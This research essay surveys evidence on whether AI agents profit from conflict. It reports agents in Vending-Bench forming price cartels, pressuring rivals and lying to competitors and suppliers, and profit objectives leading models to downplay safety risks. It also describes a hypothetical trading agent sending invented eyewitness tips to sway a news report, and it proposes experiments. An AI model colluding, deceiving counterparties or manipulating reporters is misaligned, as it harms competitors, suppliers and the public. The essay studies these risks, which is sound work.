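In September 2026 Andon Labs tested three newer models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.7. *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports four games without any collusion. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time, whereas Opus 5 had proposed or joined a price cartel in all six of its games. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games and finished with an average of $10,530, ahead of Opus 5.5 with $8,094 and Grok 4.7 with $7,930.

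Earlier versions of Claude had also improved and then regressed. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a model that joined fewer cartels than its predecessors and earned less. Less than two weeks later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) called the next model a step back. A company that checked one version of an agent for collusion would have learned little about whether the next version would collude.

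The acts that Andon Labs has reported fall mostly into two groups:

| Act | Model | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Sent competitors to expensive suppliers | Claude Opus 4.6 | Harm to competitors |
| Planned to make a competitor depend on it for wholesale stock | Claude Fable 5 | Harm to competitors |
| Offered competitors bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices | Claude Opus 5 | Collusion, backed by pressure |
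| Proposed a price floor and undercut it | GPT-5.6 Sol | Collusion, then harm to competitors |
| Lied to competitors | Grok 4.7 | Harm to competitors |

In each of these cases, the agent was a party to the conflict. None of these agents set two competitors against each other and profited from their quarrel. Sol did try to turn management against Opus, but Sol was already fighting Opus and was seeking an ally.

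Opus 5's wholesale trade could have let it gain from a price war between the shops it supplied, because a supplier sells more bottles as its customers' prices fall. But Opus also competed with those shops for customers, and it gave them discounts only if they followed its prices, so it was using its position as a supplier to prevent a price war.

The agents came closest to gaining from other people's conflict in their dealings with suppliers. Opus 5.5 was paying one supplier $1.35 for a soda and had asked for a price of $1.00 without success. It then told a second supplier that the first charged $1.00, and the second matched the invented price. Grok 4.7 and GPT-6 Sol also lied about what other suppliers charged. A buyer gains when sellers undercut each other, and these agents lied to make one seller cut its price to compete with another. The case is mild because the supplier gave one customer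 a discount and nothing indicates that the two suppliers went on to fight. The agent also had no use for the rivalry once it got the low price.

### What agents wrote to their competitors

Examples chosen for a blog post do not show how common such conduct is. Li and colleagues, one of whom works at Andon Labs, therefore classified all 2,583 emails that agents sent each other in 20 of these simulated years. The agents, which used 13 models, were told to run a profitable business, but their instructions neither encouraged nor forbade deception.

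A language model classified each email, and a program checked the emails' factual claims against the simulation's records. The researchers counted an email as misaligned if it contained a false claim, manipulation, a threat, or open or tacit collusion. In one example, Opus 4.6 wrote to a competitor as "Charlie Downs" and proposed that everyone charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. Overall, 12.6% of the emails were misaligned, and all 20 runs contained some. With two other language models as judges, the rates were 11.5% and 10.4%.

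About 65% of these emails were simply false, and many may have been mistakes, though the word "misaligned" suggests bad intentions. The researchers could read a summary of the sender's reasoning for 131 of the false emails, and the main judge found a plan to deceive in none of them, though the summaries may omit such plans. Carelessness is at least part of the explanation. Agents made 137 false claims about payments, all of which they could have checked against their bank records. In 73% of these cases, the agent had looked at the records within the previous simulated day.

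In its posts, Andon Labs calls a false statement a lie only if the agent had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. The 12.6% comes from a looser test, so it is not a rate of lying.

Li and colleagues then looked for conditions that made a misaligned email more likely. An odds ratio of 1.65 means that the odds are 65% higher, which would raise a 10% chance to about 15.5%:

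| Condition | Odds ratio | Plausible range (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| The other agent had recently sent a misaligned email | 1.65 | 1.25 to 2.18 |
| The sender was low on stock | 1.58 | 1.09 to 2.29 |
| Each further 30 days of the year | 0.895 | 0.836 to 0.959 |
| The sender's revenue was falling | 0.85 | 0.28 to 2.45 |
| The same company had made both models | 1.12 | 0.74 to 1.68 |

The effect of time accumulated, and by the end of the year the odds were about a quarter of what they had been at the start. The result for revenue rests on only 196 emails, so money trouble could still matter. The link with low stock is less secure, because it weakened when either of the other judges did the classifying. More capable models, measured by what they earned alone, were neither more nor less likely to send misaligned emails, and did not single out weaker competitors.

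The first row matters most for anyone worried about instigators. If agents answer bad conduct with bad conduct, a third party might be able to start a conflict between two of them with a single false or hostile message. The finding also held when the researchers compared each agent with its own usual behaviour, so it is not only due to some agents being worse than others. But it is still a correlation, and a pair of agents might both misbehave because they were already in a price war.

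The researchers also had no category for an agent setting two others against each other. Suppose an agent warns one competitor by email that another plans to undercut it. If the email is true, contains no threat and proposes no cartel, it would count as neutral even if it started a price war. The emails still exist, so someone could pick out those in which an agent tells one competitor about another and check whether those two then cut their prices or stopped trading.

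### Profit in the instructions

Every agent in the Arena had the job of making money, so we can't tell from the emails how that job affected their conduct. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) reports an experiment that varied the objective. Eight models reviewed documents for a fictional manufacturer. Each document contained a possible danger and an expert's reassurance. In one, workplace accidents had risen from one to two to four over three quarters, but the safety coordinator noted that the total was still below the level the company had to report.

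The models' instructions came in three versions. The first gave no objective. The second gave maximising the company's profitability as the primary objective, and defined good judgement as neither raising routine matters nor missing serious ones. The third added the consequences of both kinds of mistake. Each of the eight models was run 50 times on every combination of three documents and three versions, for a total of 3,600 trials.

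Adding the profit objective made models accept the reassurance more often, by 6.8 percentage points. They recommended telling the board in 60.5% of trials, down from 74.4%. Their reasoning mentioned the danger in more than 99% of trials, but they rated it as less severe than without the profit objective.

The models varied widely around the average. OpenAI's o4-mini and xAI's Grok 3 Mini shifted by more than 15 points, while Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Qwen model barely changed, so telling an agent to make money doesn't inevitably cause the effect. All eight models are old by now.

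The effect isn't limited to profit either. In a follow-up with four models, So removed the advice about routine and serious matters and changed only the objective. "Maximize efficiency" and "maximize growth" each raised acceptance by 9.7 points, the profit objective by 8.3 and "sound business judgment" by 7.2. An objective that mentioned only safety raised it by 0.6, indistinguishable from zero. Any ordinary business aim seems to have been enough to tip a borderline decision towards acceptance.

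A company could give its agent very similar evidence about a dispute, although none of these documents described one. In another of the documents, near-accidents were unusually common on the night shift, and a manager attributed this to better reporting. On the dispute platform, complaints might rise after the agent changes its wording, and a manager might say that customers have become more willing to complain. An agent with a profit objective may accept that explanation too readily. It would then let disputes continue, the mildest of the four degrees of involvement, without planning to cause them.

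### Upvotes on Moltbook

An agent can also work for approval instead of money. Moltbook, which opened in January 2026, is a discussion site where AI agents post, comment and vote, and people are only supposed to read. Unlike the models in *Moloch's Bargain*, Moltbook's agents were not trained on the votes, but they could see the votes and respond to them.

*MoltNet* (2026), a study of Moltbook, found that agents posted more after receiving upvotes. Within threads, hostile comments tended to draw hostile replies, but the agents rarely escalated and usually left an argument instead of pursuing it. In the experiment with three agents rewriting the same program, by contrast, agents sabotaged one another within hours. Those agents had orders they could not all carry out, whereas an agent on Moltbook loses nothing by leaving a thread.

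David Holtz's *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) suggests an even simpler reason why arguments died out. In the site's first few days, more than nine in ten comments received no reply. An instigator would struggle to start a conflict on a site where agents seldom respond to each other.

It is also unclear how many of the posters were agents acting on their own. The security firm Wiz found an exposed database showing that about 17,000 people owned some 1.5 million registered agents, and people could post while posing as agents. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) tried to use timing to separate autonomous posts from those prompted by people. Many agents visit the site on a fixed schedule, so irregular posting suggests that a person is prompting them. By that test, none of the episodes that made the site famous began with a clearly autonomous agent.

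These doubts affect both findings about hostility. A person may have told an agent to write the hostile comment that started a thread. An agent that visits every few hours may drop out of an argument because it never sees the reply, not because it is peaceable. Records of each agent's instructions and visits would help researchers check these explanations. To find out whether any agent had a stake in conflict, they would also need to know whether its posts earned more upvotes when other agents argued underneath them.

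### Bets on war

A typical prediction market contract pays $1 if a stated event happens by a certain date and nothing otherwise. Someone who buys 10,000 contracts on an invasion at 5 cents each pays $500 and makes a $9,500 profit if the invasion happens by that date. The buyer does not need an insurable interest, so this is the kind of bet on strangers' misfortune that Parliament tried to stop in the eighteenth century.

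Every contract also has someone on the other side, who gains if the event does not happen. If some traders would profit from a war, others would lose the same amount, so the market as a whole has no stake in war, unlike an arms industry. Hardly any trader can start an invasion, but a contract pays out according to a source, such as a newspaper report or a map, and influencing that source can be much easier.

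Polymarket, a large prediction market, settled some contracts using a map of the fighting in Ukraine published by the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group. In November 2025 the map briefly showed a Russian advance in the town of Myrnohrad, around the time a contract about the town was due to settle. The institute said the change was unauthorised. The timing suggests that someone changed the map to win a bet, but does not prove it.

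In March 2026 Emanuel Fabian, military correspondent of *The Times of Israel*, reported that gamblers had threatened him over an article saying that an Iranian missile had struck Israel. They wanted him to change it so that their bets would pay. Their motive is clear because they told him, but they were trying to change a report about the war rather than the war itself.

Other bets suggest only that someone knew about an event in advance. In January 2026 a Polymarket trader made more than $400,000 from a bet that Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, would lose power. The trader had placed the bet shortly before American forces seized Maduro. The trader may have had inside information without being able to affect the operation, whereas a soldier who helped plan it would have had both the information and the means to affect it.

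In 2011, the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission adopted a rule against contracts on war, terrorism or assassination on the exchanges it supervises. Polymarket offered its war contracts through an exchange outside the United States. In March 2026, it published rules that bar people from trading on events they are in a position to influence. Parliament had singled out a shipowner's employees in 1909 for the same reason. Polymarket's rule is hard to enforce when traders use anonymous accounts, and it does little about someone who buys first and then gains influence by writing to a journalist.

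The suspects in these cases were people, but Polymarket has published code for building AI agents that trade on it. An agent that can also send emails would have the same means and financial motive as the gamblers who wrote to Fabian. Suppose it holds 10,000 contracts that depend on one news report. A message that raises the chance of a favourable correction by one percentage point is worth $100 to the agent and takes almost no effort to send. A threat would be a crime, but a polite email with an invented eyewitness might work better and look like any other tip. The company running the agent could remove the opportunity by not letting the same agent trade on an event and contact the people who report on it.

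### Paying the same agent in three ways

What an agent earned from conflict among others did not vary in the vending machine or Moltbook cases, so they cannot show that an agent worsens a conflict because it gains. A fairly simple experiment could test this by keeping the mediating agent, disputants and complaints the same and changing only whether the agent is paid a flat fee, a fee for each dispute, or a fee for each settlement. Each payment scheme would be run for 200 episodes.

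Suppose that 40 of the 200 episodes end in a dispute under the flat fee and 60 under the fee per dispute, or 20% against 30%. The usual test divides the difference by its standard error, a measure of how much it would vary by chance:

z = (0.30 − 0.20) / √(0.25 × 0.75 × (1/200 + 1/200)) ≈ 2.3

Here 0.25 is the share of disputes in the two groups together. If payment made no difference, a gap this large in either direction would occur about 2% of the time. That would be reasonable evidence if this were the only comparison. But three payments give three pairs to compare, and a common correction would require a z of about 2.4, which the result narrowly misses. Even if the true rates were 20% and 30%, an experiment of this size would fail to reach the ordinary threshold of 1.96 about a third of the time. Reliably detecting a rise from 20% to 25% would take around 1,100 episodes per group.

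An agent paid for settlements might start small quarrels that it knows how to end, because it can't settle a dispute that never began. If the settlement-fee group had more disputes than the flat-fee group and settled most of them, the agent would be gaining from conflict, but counting only unsettled disputes would not reveal this. The researchers should therefore record how many disputes began, how many ended badly and what the disputants lost.

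An agent that is paid per dispute and decides what gets recorded as one could also collect fees by recording harmless questions as disputes, without making anybody angrier. A person or program that does not know how the agent was paid should count the disputes, based on what the buyers and sellers wrote and did.

The wording of the contract is a harder problem, because an agent told that it earns 20 for each dispute may read this as an instruction to produce disputes, or may suspect a test. One sentence about deception changed how agents played Cooperate to Compete. The researchers could add a fourth group, told that the same fee per dispute goes to a charity. If the agent caused as many disputes for the charity as for itself, the wording would be a more likely explanation than its own gain, though it might also care about the charity.

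Average pay should be about the same in every group, since an agent that expects to earn more may work harder at any task. The disputants should include people, or at least several different models. Copies of one model may all react badly to the same phrase, and 200 episodes would then contain much less information than they appear to.

Even a clear difference would apply only to an agent that reads about its pay. A company that trains an agent on its income may never mention the fee, and the agent may learn sharper wording without knowing that it earns more that way. To test this, researchers could train three copies of the agent, one under each payment, and then give them all the same complaints with no fee. If the copy trained on disputes still caused more of them, the payment would have taught it a habit that changing the contract later would not remove.
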